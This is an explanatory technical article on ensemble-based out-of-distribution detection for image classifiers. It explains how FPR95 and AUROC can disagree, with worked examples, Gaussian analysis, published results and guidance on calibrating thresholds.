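# Ensembles of models and prediction heads for out-of-distribution detection: false-positive rates, AUROC and accuracy

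## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and measuring the errors

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a model's training data, which makes it in-distribution (ID), or from a different source, which makes it OOD. In most benchmarks, OOD inputs belong to none of the classes the model learned. The detector is usually built on an ordinary classifier, and a common way to improve it is to use an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models or of several prediction heads on one model.

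A classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, has one output for each class. Its last layer produces ten numbers, called logits, and a softmax function turns them into ten probabilities that add up to one. If the classifier is given a photograph of a house number from another collection, SVHN, none of the ten labels is right, but the probabilities still add up to one. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of running a trained network on one photograph from each collection. The network's highest probability was 1.0 for the CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for the house number.

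Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, describe such classifiers as failing silently. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Part of the cause is the softmax, which exponentiates the logits and so turns a modest lead for one class into near-certainty. But they also found that the top probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when both are high. A detector can therefore compute a score for each input, such as this probability, then accept the input as ID if the score reaches a threshold and flag it as OOD otherwise. Performance on the original classification task is measured separately by ID accuracy, the share of ID test inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

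### New classes and changed conditions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives an airplane. This is a semantic shift: the input belongs to a new class, so none of the network's labels can be correct. A covariate shift changes the input but not its correct label, as with a blurry photograph or a cartoon of a dog. A good detector flags the airplane and accepts the blurry dog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark for detectors, therefore counts the blurry dog as an in-distribution input.

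New classes also differ in how similar they are to the training data. CIFAR-10 has classes for automobiles and trucks but none for pickup trucks, so a pickup is a near-OOD input, one that closely resembles the training data. The house number is far-OOD because it plainly differs from all ten classes.

### Five scores from a single network

In the table below, zᵢ is the logit for class i, and pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) is its softmax probability. The feature vector h is the output of the second-to-last layer for the input. For the Mahalanobis distance, μᵢ is the average feature vector of the training inputs in class i, and C is a covariance matrix shared by all classes.

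| Score | Formula or procedure | On familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | maxᵢ pᵢ | high |
| Entropy | −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ | low |
| Energy | −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) | low |
| Mahalanobis distance | minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μᵢ) | low |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | scale all feature vectors to length one; take the distance from h to its k-th closest training vector | low |

Papers often flip the sign of the last four, so that a higher score always means a more familiar input.

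Maximum softmax probability and entropy depend only on the softmax probabilities, which depend only on the gaps between logits. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (5, −5, −5) therefore give identical softmax outputs, but their energies are about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues show algebraically that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. ID inputs tend to have a low energy and a large top logit, so adding the two cancels some of the signal. The two images above had nearly equal top probabilities, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11, so a threshold can separate them. However, *TriScore* (2026) points out that some classes get systematically larger logits regardless of what the image shows, and the raw energy includes this bias. It corrects for this by subtracting the average ID logits before computing the energy.

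Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They treat each class as a Gaussian distribution in feature space and measure how far an input lies from the nearest one, with C setting the scale in each direction. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption on real feature vectors and rejected it. Their nearest-neighbour score doesn't need this assumption, but it requires storing the training set's feature vectors. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10.

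Li and colleagues object to both logit and feature scores. They argue that logit scores measure whether the network is unsure which label to assign, and feature scores measure whether the features look unusual, but neither measures whether the input came from the training distribution. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not rewarded features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in feature space and the Mahalanobis score did barely better than chance. Li and colleagues extend the objection to ensembles. They seem right that any score that uses such a network will make some errors. Their objection doesn't establish how many errors one detector makes compared with another, and in practice the differences are large.

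### Whole models, or several heads on one backbone

A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks trained separately on the same data, each with random starting weights and a random order of training examples. Its prediction is the average of the M members' probabilities, p(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y|x). Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, established it as a way to estimate uncertainty; until then people had used ensembles of networks mostly to gain accuracy. They recommended five members. Giving each member its own random resample of the data, the traditional way to make members differ, hurt their results. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data. They also trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The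 entropy of the averaged prediction on the letters rose as they added members, and the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. An ensemble also allows new scores, such as mutual information, which measures how much the members disagree. Five remains a common size. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022), for example, uses five image classifiers that differ only in their random seeds.

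An ensemble can also share one backbone, the part of the network that turns an input into features, among several heads, small final parts that each turn those features into a prediction. If the members differ only in their last layer or layers, the result is a last-layer ensemble. The usual motive is to save memory, as *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) notes in its survey of earlier work. The idea is at least as old as deep ensembles in their modern form. In *Why M Heads are Better than One*, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015) proposed TreeNets, ensembles whose members share some of their parameters. *HumanoidNDM* (2026) applies the design to robotics. All members share one Transformer that encodes the robot's recent states and actions, and each head makes its own prediction of the next state. The heads train on different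 random subsets of each batch, which is the only part of the training that encourages them to differ. A limitation of sharing is that if the backbone gives dogs the features of cats, every head receives the same misleading features.

### FPR95 and AUROC, worked by hand

Suppose a detector gives twenty ID inputs the scores 4, 7, 9, 10, 11, 12 and every whole number from 13 to 26. It gives five OOD inputs the scores 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12. A higher score means the detector rates the input as more familiar.

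FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Here 95% of the twenty ID inputs is nineteen, so the threshold has to be 7, which rejects only the ID input with a score of 4. Two of the five OOD inputs, with scores of 8 and 12, also reach the threshold, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting as half. There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs to check:

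| OOD score | ID inputs that score higher (ties = ½) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 |
| 5 | 19 |
| 8 | 18 |
| 12 | 14½ |
| Total | 91½ of 100 |

AUROC is therefore 0.915, or 91.5% as many papers write it. A detector that guesses gets 50%, and a perfect one 100%.

The name "false-positive rate" can be misread because this convention treats ID as the positive class. A false positive is therefore an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID. False alarms, where the detector flags an ID input as OOD, are the other kind of error, and the threshold fixes their rate at 5%. The language of statistical testing may be clearer. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, treat detection as a test of the null hypothesis that the input is ID. The 5% is then the rate at which the test rejects a true null hypothesis, and FPR95 is the rate at which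 it fails to reject a false one. Setting the threshold requires no OOD data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes the procedure for nearest-neighbour distances, which is to compute the distance for every reference input, sort the distances, and set the threshold so that the chosen fraction of false alarms lies beyond it.

Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, so results carry over between settings with different proportions of them, but they can make a detector look better than it is when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose the toy detector processes 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. It catches 60 of those but also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs (5%), so only about one flag in nine is correct.

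False-positive rates vary widely across detectors and OOD datasets. On a CIFAR-10 network, averaged over five OOD datasets, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 57.67% for maximum softmax probability, 38.02% for energy, 37.94% for the Mahalanobis score and 29.15% for nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis score missed 9.24% of the house numbers in SVHN but 83.50% of the scene photographs in Places365. It had a lower average FPR95 than maximum softmax probability but also the lowest average AUROC of the four, 86.50% against 90.86% for maximum softmax probability, so which detector is better can depend on the measure.

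### When a paper makes OOD the positive class

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses the opposite convention, treating OOD inputs as positive. Its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. Lower FPR95 is better under both conventions, but the quantity measured is different.

The toy scores show how much the two conventions can differ. To catch at least 95% of five OOD inputs, the detector must catch all five, so it has to flag every input that scores 12 or below. That includes six of the twenty ID inputs, or 30%, compared with 40% under the first convention. If the OOD input that scores 12 scored 27 instead, above every ID input, the first figure would stay at 40% because the detector already missed that input. The second would rise to 100%, because catching that input would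 mean flagging every ID input too. With more OOD inputs, one stray score would matter less, but the second figure would still depend on the most familiar-looking OOD inputs, whereas the first depends on the least familiar-looking ID inputs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC does not depend on which class is treated as positive. If the positive class is swapped and the signs of the scores are flipped, the same pairs of inputs stay in the right order.

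FPR95 figures are not comparable between papers that take OOD inputs as positive and papers that take ID inputs as positive. For maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues, with OOD as positive, report an average FPR95 of 34.9%, and Liu and colleagues, with ID as positive, report 51.04%. Their AUROCs are close, at 89.3% and 90.90%. The two teams used different test datasets, which may account for some of the gap in FPR95, but the two FPR95 figures would not be comparable even on identical data. Sun and colleagues also take ID as positive. So do Lee and colleagues in their work on the Mahalanobis score, but they report the complement of FPR95, which is the share of OOD inputs detected when 95% of ID inputs are accepted. Their 90.9% corresponds to an FPR95 of 9.1%. OpenOOD takes OOD as positive, so the FPR@95 on its leaderboard follows the same convention as the figures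 of Hendrycks and colleagues.

### How OpenOOD groups its datasets

OpenOOD reports near-OOD and far-OOD results separately, averaging AUROC over the datasets in each group. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet because they show particular objects, as CIFAR-10 does. The far group contains handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers, textures and scenes (Places365). Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the training classes.

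Grouping datasets by content doesn't work well for ImageNet-1K, because almost any object resembles something in its 1,000 varied classes. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the datasets by how hard existing detectors found them, with SSB-hard and NINCO in the near group and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O in the far group. Near-OOD inputs are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly because the groups were defined that way. When datasets are grouped by content, near-OOD inputs are not always harder. On CIFAR-100, maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 80.27% on the near group and 77.76% on the far group.

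The protocol also sets aside ID and OOD images for tuning, and the OOD classes used for tuning never appear in the test. Earlier papers had sometimes tuned their methods on the test data, which makes results look better than they are. Except on ImageNet-1K, each result averages three training runs. On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across runs was 0.25 points for maximum softmax probability and 2.40 for the Mahalanobis score, so a gain of a point or two from a single run may be due to chance.

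No method was best in every test. Nearest-neighbour distance had a higher near-OOD AUROC than maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10 (90.64% versus 88.03%) but a lower one on ImageNet-1K (71.10% versus 76.02%). OpenOOD also has a full-spectrum setting, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the trained classes to the ID data. A detector must accept these images while still flagging unfamiliar classes. In this setting, the near-OOD AUROC of maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-1K fell from 76.02% to 60.79%.

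## How the false-positive rate can fall while AUROC gets worse

A change to a detector, such as replacing one network with an ensemble, can improve FPR95 by lowering it but worsen AUROC by lowering that too. This can happen because FPR95 describes the detector at one threshold, while AUROC averages over all thresholds.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a detector performs at every threshold. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, constructs the curve by lowering a threshold from the highest score to the lowest and recording two rates at each position. When ID is the positive class, the height of the curve is the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts, and the horizontal position is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts.

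FPR95 is the false-positive rate at which the ROC curve reaches a true-positive rate of 95%. The threshold there is the score that 5% of ID inputs fall below, so it depends on the least familiar-looking ID inputs. Raising the scores of all the remaining ID inputs would leave FPR95 unchanged but would usually increase AUROC.

To relate the two measures exactly, let FPR(β) be the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts a share β of ID inputs. Then

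AUROC = 1 − ∫₀¹ FPR(β) dβ.

AUROC is one minus the average false-positive rate, and FPR95 is one of the values in that average. FPR(β) never falls as β rises, so if FPR95 is 30%, FPR(β) is at most 30% for β below 0.95 and at least 30% for β above it. This allows any AUROC from 66.5% to 98.5%. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives an example of two ROC curves with the same area. With the false-positive rate limited to 10%, one curve reaches a true-positive rate of 80% and the other only 50%.

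### A Gaussian example

Suppose OOD scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ID scores follow a Gaussian distribution with mean d and standard deviation s. We can fix the OOD mean and standard deviation without loss of generality, because shifting or rescaling all the scores changes neither the false-positive rate nor AUROC. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x.

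For AUROC, draw one ID score and one OOD score independently. Their difference is Gaussian with mean d and variance 1 + s², and AUROC is the probability that it is positive:

AUROC = Φ(d / √(1 + s²)).

For FPR95, 95% of a Gaussian distribution lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, so the threshold is d − 1.645s. The share of OOD scores above this threshold is

FPR95 = 1 − Φ(d − 1.645s) = Φ(1.645s − d).

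The table compares a "wide" detector, whose ID scores are as spread out as its OOD scores, with a "narrow" one, whose ID scores are closer together but also closer to the OOD scores.

| | Wide (d = 2, s = 1) | Narrow (d = 1.5, s = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| OOD accepted when 80% of ID is accepted | 12.3% | 16.0% |
| OOD accepted when 95% of ID is accepted (FPR95) | 36.1% | 30.4% |
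| OOD accepted when 99% of ID is accepted | 62.8% | 45.9% |

The narrow detector's average ID score is 0.5 closer to the OOD scores than the wide detector's, which worsens both measures. But its ID scores also have a shorter lower tail, so the threshold is only 0.987 below the ID mean instead of 1.645. The threshold therefore rises from 0.355 to 0.513 despite the lower mean, and fewer OOD inputs reach it. The narrower spread improves AUROC less, because √(1 + s²) falls only from 1.414 to 1.166. With s = 0.6, any d between 1.34 and 1.65 gives a lower FPR95 and a lower AUROC than the wide detector. An ensemble could have this effect if averaging raised the scores of ID inputs that a single network had scored unusually low, while also bringing the average ID and OOD scores closer together.

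The two ROC curves cross. The wide detector's curve is higher at first. When each detector accepts 5% of OOD inputs, the wide one accepts 64% of ID inputs and the narrow one accepts 40%. The curves meet where both detectors accept 22.7% of OOD inputs and 89.4% of ID inputs. Beyond that point the narrow detector's curve is higher, so it accepts 95% of ID inputs at a lower false-positive rate.

Which detector has the lower FPR95 also depends on which class is positive. With OOD as positive, the wide detector still has an FPR95 of 36.1%, but the narrow one has 59.5%. The same change to a detector can therefore lower FPR95 in one paper and raise it in another that treats the other class as positive.

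### Published results in which the measures disagree

This also happens with real detectors. Xia and Bouganis scored one five-network ensemble by the average of its members' entropies ("average entropy"), by the entropy of their averaged prediction ("ensemble entropy") and by their average energy. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists ImageNet results for many single-network scores, including ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly perturbs the input, and a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance. Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, compared single-network scores and last-layer ensembles on CIFAR-10. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, classified satellite images with spiking networks, whose units exchange discrete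 pulses. They attached five heads to each backbone and used mutual information (MI) as one of their scores.

Each cell below gives FPR95 first and AUROC second, in percent.

| Source and OOD data | Lower FPR95 | Higher AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Bouganis, average over datasets | Average entropy: 57.48, 88.07 | Ensemble entropy: 57.97, 88.21 |
| Xia and Bouganis, Near-ImageNet-200 | Average energy: 80.47, 77.60 | Ensemble entropy: 80.85, 79.70 |
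| *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, average over datasets | Relative Mahalanobis: 50.56, 82.63 | ODIN: 55.38, 83.58 |
| Gillis and Spadon, far-OOD | Maximum softmax probability: 28.2, 90.9 | Energy: 36.4, 91.5 |
| Anumasa and colleagues, UCM aerial images | One backbone, MI: 21.90, 94.67 | Three backbones, MI: 25.83, 95.97 |

The differences in the first row are too small to matter. Xia and Bouganis tested only one ensemble, so they couldn't compare these differences with the variation between ensembles. On Near-ImageNet-200, whose classes resemble the training classes, the FPR95 difference is again slight, but the AUROC difference is about two points.

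In the spiking networks, going from one backbone to three raised AUROC but also raised FPR95 by 3.9 points, with standard deviations of 1.9 points for one backbone and 3.4 for three. The extra backbones alone probably did not cause the higher FPR95. When Anumasa and colleagues scored the same configurations by maximum softmax probability, going from one backbone to three cut FPR95 from 23.41% to 14.75% and raised AUROC from 94.82% to 97.12%. The two metrics diverged more for a second type of network, tested on satellite images that resemble the training classes. Three backbones with five heads each had an MI-based AUROC of 90.58%, against 90.44% for five complete networks, but their FPR95 was 39.48%, against 31.15%. Anumasa and colleagues conclude that a better overall ranking does not always give the best result at a fixed threshold.

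Gillis and Spadon scored a last-layer ensemble by the average difference between pairs of heads and got an AUROC of 81.7% and an FPR95 of 100% on near-OOD inputs. Another disagreement score had an AUROC of 78.5% and the same FPR95. They don't explain these results in the text or the supporting information.

Tied scores are a likely explanation. Gillis and Spadon follow OpenOOD's protocol for CIFAR-10, which treats OOD as the positive class. Their ensemble had no penalty to keep its heads different, so the heads may have agreed so closely on many inputs that their disagreement rounded to zero. Suppose this happens to 6% of OOD inputs and 40% of ID inputs. Catching 95% of OOD inputs then requires flagging some with zero disagreement. Because zero is the lowest possible score, a threshold that includes them flags every input, and FPR95 is 100%. AUROC could still be as high as 95%, because only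 6% of the OOD-ID pairs include an OOD input with zero disagreement. Consistent with this explanation, the ensemble that Gillis and Spadon trained to keep its heads different had an FPR95 of about 66% with the same pairwise score. The 100% would be harder to explain if ID were the positive class, because at least 5% of ID inputs would need to have as much disagreement as the most extreme OOD input, which is unlikely in large datasets.

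### Lower FPR95 with losses in both AUROC and accuracy

An ensemble could also lower FPR95 while both AUROC and ID accuracy fall. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, report this result for BatchEnsemble, whose members share one set of weights and differ only in how they rescale it. They trained on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as OOD inputs. FPR95 was 31.8% for a single network and 29.7% for BatchEnsemble, but AUROC fell from 89.3% to 88.8% and accuracy from 94.1% to 93.8%. The 95% confidence intervals for FPR95, over five seeds, were ±7.1 points for the single network and ±6.1 for BatchEnsemble, so the apparent gain may be noise. A deep ensemble in the same experiment improved all three measures, with an FPR95 of 19.9%, an AUROC of 92.4% and an accuracy of 95.2%.

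Anumasa and colleagues found a much larger drop in FPR95, but their comparison is between two ensembles. On satellite images with no counterpart among the training classes, two backbones, each with five heads, had an MI-based FPR95 of 33.01%, against 40.32% for five complete networks. AUROC fell from 93.66% to 93.46%, well within the standard deviation of 1.12 points, and ID accuracy fell from 98.44% to 98.16%. With only one backbone, FPR95 fell by just 1.2 points, while AUROC fell by 3.2 points and accuracy by 0.9.

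In one of Xia and Bouganis's comparisons, on Near-ImageNet-200, replacing a single network's entropy with an ensemble's average energy lowered FPR95 from 82.33% to 80.47% but also lowered AUROC from 78.18% to 77.60%. The ensemble classified ID inputs more accurately than the single network. The AUROC loss came from switching from entropy to energy, since ensembling raised AUROC from 75.96% to 77.60% when the single network was also scored by energy.

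A single network can also have a lower false-positive rate than another but worse AUROC and accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 56 ImageNet networks that have the same architecture but different training, averaging each network's results over 21 detection scores and eight OOD datasets. Five of them had lower FPR95, AUROC and accuracy than the network with standard training. Of the five, the network trained with DINO, a method that learns features without labels, had the largest drop in FPR95. Its FPR95 was 40.19%, against 42.05% with standard training, while its AUROC was 87.46% against 89.07% and its accuracy 75.32% against 76.19%.

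In the known cases involving ensembles, either the gain or the losses are small. The trade-off can occur, but there is no evidence that it generally does.

### Which measure to use

*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) uses decision theory to show that if one detector's ROC curve lies entirely above another's, that detector is the better choice, however harmful each kind of error is. When the curves cross, neither detector is better in general, and the choice depends on how harmful and how frequent each kind of error is.

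Whether the wide or narrow detector is better depends on how bad it is to accept an OOD input. Suppose one input in 100 is OOD, accepting an OOD input is as bad as ten false alarms, and each detector uses the threshold that minimizes the total harm from its errors. Over 10,000 inputs, the wide detector's errors are as bad as about 720 false alarms, and the narrow detector's are as bad as about 560. If accepting an OOD input is as bad as 100 false alarms, the totals are about 3,160 and 3,310, so the wide detector is better.

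Someone who has decided what share of ID inputs can be wrongly flagged should compare error rates at that threshold. If 5% is acceptable, the relevant measure is FPR95. If only 1% is acceptable, it is the false-positive rate when 99% of ID inputs are accepted. AUROC is more useful when the threshold is undecided or different users will choose different ones, although it also gives weight to thresholds that hardly anyone would use, such as one that rejects half of all ID inputs.

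A published comparison usually has readers of both kinds, so it should report both measures and their spread over training seeds. The spread matters most for FPR95, which often varies more. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) tested ImageNet networks on iNaturalist photographs. Single networks had an FPR95 of 56.86 ± 1.76% and an AUROC of 87.50 ± 0.45%, while ensembles of four had 51.78 ± 0.55% and 89.09 ± 0.06%. A reported spread of zero may only mean that a single ensemble was tested. Anumasa and colleagues trained five backbones of each type and averaged over every possible subset of a given size. Only one subset contains all five, so the standard deviation for their five-network ensemble is necessarily zero. The smaller subsets also share members, so their results are more alike than those of separately trained ensembles.

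Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 100% even if one separates ID from OOD inputs over a wide range of thresholds and the other over a tiny range. Their alternative averages the false-positive and false-negative rates over every threshold between 0 and 1. However, they acknowledge that transforming the scores changes the result. A detector could therefore improve on this measure without changing how it ranks any inputs.

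### Setting the threshold on held-out data

A deployed detector needs one threshold for all the unfamiliar inputs it may receive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting it on ID data or on OOD inputs that the final test does not use. One of their two example detectors for CIFAR-10 uses ODIN. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ID inputs, it missed 4.30% of Tiny ImageNet inputs but 50.92% of house numbers. When they chose the threshold using CIFAR-100 images, it missed 17.00% of house numbers, but false alarms rose from 5% to 19.56%.

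The threshold should be set on ID inputs that the networks did not train on. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that a detector with a threshold set on training data flagged 1.94 times as many ID inputs as intended, because features varied differently on the test data than on the training data. At a target of 5%, that would be nearly 10%. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) instead takes the threshold from the scores of a separate calibration set.

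*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), on detecting deliberately manipulated inputs, proves a rule for small samples that also works here. For scores where higher means more familiar, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) amounts to the following procedure:

1. Compute the detector's score for n held-out ID inputs and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose the acceptable false-alarm rate α and calculate j = (n + 1)α, rounded down.
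3. Use the j-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag any input that scores below it.

The detector then flags a new ID input with probability at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets. With α = 5%, it needs at least 19 held-out inputs, because with fewer, j is zero and it has to accept everything. The rule assumes that future ID inputs come from the same source as the calibration inputs, so a change of camera or season requires new calibration data.

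In the earlier hand-worked example, the threshold of 7 accepted 95% of the twenty ID inputs, but it was the second-lowest of their scores, so a new ID input would have a 2 in 21 chance (9.5%) of falling below it. The rule gives j = 1 and a threshold of 4, which reduces the chance to 1 in 21 (4.8%), but the detector then accepts three of the five OOD inputs instead of two.

An ensemble needs its own threshold because combining members changes the distribution of scores. Replacing the wide detector with the narrow one but keeping the old threshold of 0.355 would eliminate the entire improvement in FPR95, since the new detector would accept 97% of ID inputs and still accept 36% of OOD inputs.

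### Sampling error in the 5% tail

Even a correctly set threshold depends on which ID inputs happen to be in the calibration set. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* that, with the rule above, the share of future ID inputs that the detector flags follows a Beta(j, n + 1 − j) distribution. They drew 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images each from a collection of more than 530,000 images of house numbers, and the false-positive rates closely matched this distribution.

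For a 5% target, this distribution gives the ranges below. The last column applies them to the wide detector, whose true FPR95 is 36.1%.

| Held-out ID inputs | ID inputs flagged (95% range) | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% | 24% to 55% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 32% to 41% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 35% to 38% |

A small error in the threshold has a large effect because few ID scores lie in the tail, while many OOD scores do. For the wide detector, each percentage point of error in the false-alarm rate changes the share of OOD inputs accepted by about 3.6 points. With 1,000 ID inputs, the resulting standard error is about 2.5 points for FPR95 but 0.4 for AUROC, which uses all the ID scores. The narrow detector's true advantage in FPR95 is 5.7 points, but at this sample size its range is 28% to 33%, which overlaps the wide detector's. Sampling 1,000 OOD inputs adds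 a further error of about 1.5 points. Training more seeds and testing them on the same images doesn't remove either error.

Novello and colleagues propose reporting a conservative version of each measure. They replace the observed false-positive rate with an upper bound that holds at every threshold with 99% probability, then recompute AUROC. On OpenOOD's near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC of nearest-neighbour distance from 90.7% to 89.69%, and that of maximum softmax probability from 87.68% to 86.56%. They note that the leading methods on benchmarks like this often differ by less than one percentage point.

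## Why averaging helps, and which score to average

A network trained from one random start may give an ID photograph an unusually low score, while a network trained from another scores it normally. Averaging the two scores brings the photograph's score closer to those of other ID inputs, so the spread of scores narrows. In the Gaussian example, a narrower spread lowered FPR95. The spread narrows less when the members often make the same errors.

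### The variance of an averaged score

Let S₁, …, S_M be the scores that M members give to a random ID input. Suppose that each score has variance σ² across inputs and that any two members' scores have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by M². There are M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

Var = [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ²(1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M.

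Averaging five members with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 leaves 84% of a single member's variance, while a correlation of 0.2 leaves 36%. Adding more members cannot reduce the variance below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation and σ² is the variance of a single member.

In the earlier example, the "wide" detector's ID and OOD scores both have a standard deviation of 1, and their means are 2 apart. If averaging multiplies both standard deviations by r, then FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − 2/r) and AUROC = Φ(2 / (r√2)).

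| Detector | Variance left | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 100% | 36.1% | 92.1% |
| Five members, correlation 0.8 | 84% | 29.6% | 93.9% |
| Unlimited members, correlation 0.8 | 80% | 27.7% | 94.3% |
| Five members, correlation 0.2 | 36% | 4.6% | 99.1% |

Lowering the correlation between members helps far more than adding more of them, which is why much work on ensembles aims to make members err differently.

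The calculation assumes that the ID and OOD means stay fixed. They do if the detector averages scores and all members have the same means, because the mean of an average is the average of the means. They may change if the detector averages the members' probabilities and then computes a score. The correlation must also be measured separately for ID and OOD inputs. Pooling the two groups overstates it, because every reasonable member gives OOD inputs lower scores on average.

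### What Jensen's inequality guarantees

Xia and Bouganis give an argument for averaging that needs no assumption about Gaussian scores or correlations. Step by step, it runs as follows:

1. OOD detection is binary classification. Each input x has a true label s, which is either ID or OOD.
2. A linear function can turn a member's score U, where higher means less familiar, into a probability: P(OOD | x) = aU(x) + b. The constants a and b keep the result between 0 and 1.
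3. Every member uses the same a and b. Averaging the members' scores is then equivalent to averaging their probabilities.
4. The log loss, −log P(s | x), is a convex function of P. Jensen's inequality therefore applies: −log[(1/M) Σₘ Pₘ(s | x)] ≤ −(1/M) Σₘ log Pₘ(s | x).
5. The inequality holds for every input, so it also holds on average over any test set.

The averaged detector's log loss is therefore never higher than the members' average log loss, and it is lower if the members give different probabilities for at least one input. Xia and Bouganis conclude that ensembles detect OOD inputs better because their members make different detection errors and compensate for one another.

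The bound covers log loss only, and FPR95 and AUROC depend on how the detector ranks inputs. A small example shows how far apart these can be. Three members each give one ID input and one OOD input a probability of being OOD:

| | ID input | OOD input | Log loss | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | yes |
| Member B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | yes |
| Member C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.30 | no |
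| Average of the three | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.92 | no |

Averaging brings the log loss below the members' average of 1.17, as guaranteed by the inequality. But it also lowers AUROC from an average of 67% to 0% and raises FPR95 from an average of 33% to 100%. Member C is wrong by a wider margin than A and B are right, so it outweighs them both. The averaged detector can still have a higher log loss than A or B alone, as it does here, because the guarantee is relative to the average member, not the best one.

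*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that, for linear classifiers of two Gaussian classes, an ensemble's accuracy gap between ID data and shifted data, after a transformation, is at most the average member's gap. This theorem is less relevant to detection because it covers covariate shift and doesn't bound the error rate of a detector for new classes.

### Averaging probabilities, entropies or energies

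The most common choice is ensemble entropy, the entropy of the averaged probabilities. With p̄ for those probabilities and H for entropy, it is related to average entropy by

H[p̄] = (1/M) Σₘ H[pₘ] + MI.

The first term on the right is the average entropy. The second is mutual information (MI), which also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members' predictions from p̄. MI is never negative, because entropy is concave and Jensen's inequality applies again. Many papers call the left side total uncertainty, the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity that more training data would not remove), and MI epistemic uncertainty (the part that comes from the model's lack of knowledge).

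The variance formula applies directly to average entropy. Ensemble entropy is average entropy plus mutual information (MI), so it also shifts the mean scores. This helps if MI is larger on OOD inputs than on ID inputs and hurts if it is smaller.

A detector can also average the members' energies. But the scale of the energies can differ between networks, and a member whose energies vary more has more influence on the average. Dividing each member's energy by its standard deviation on held-out ID inputs would correct this imbalance.

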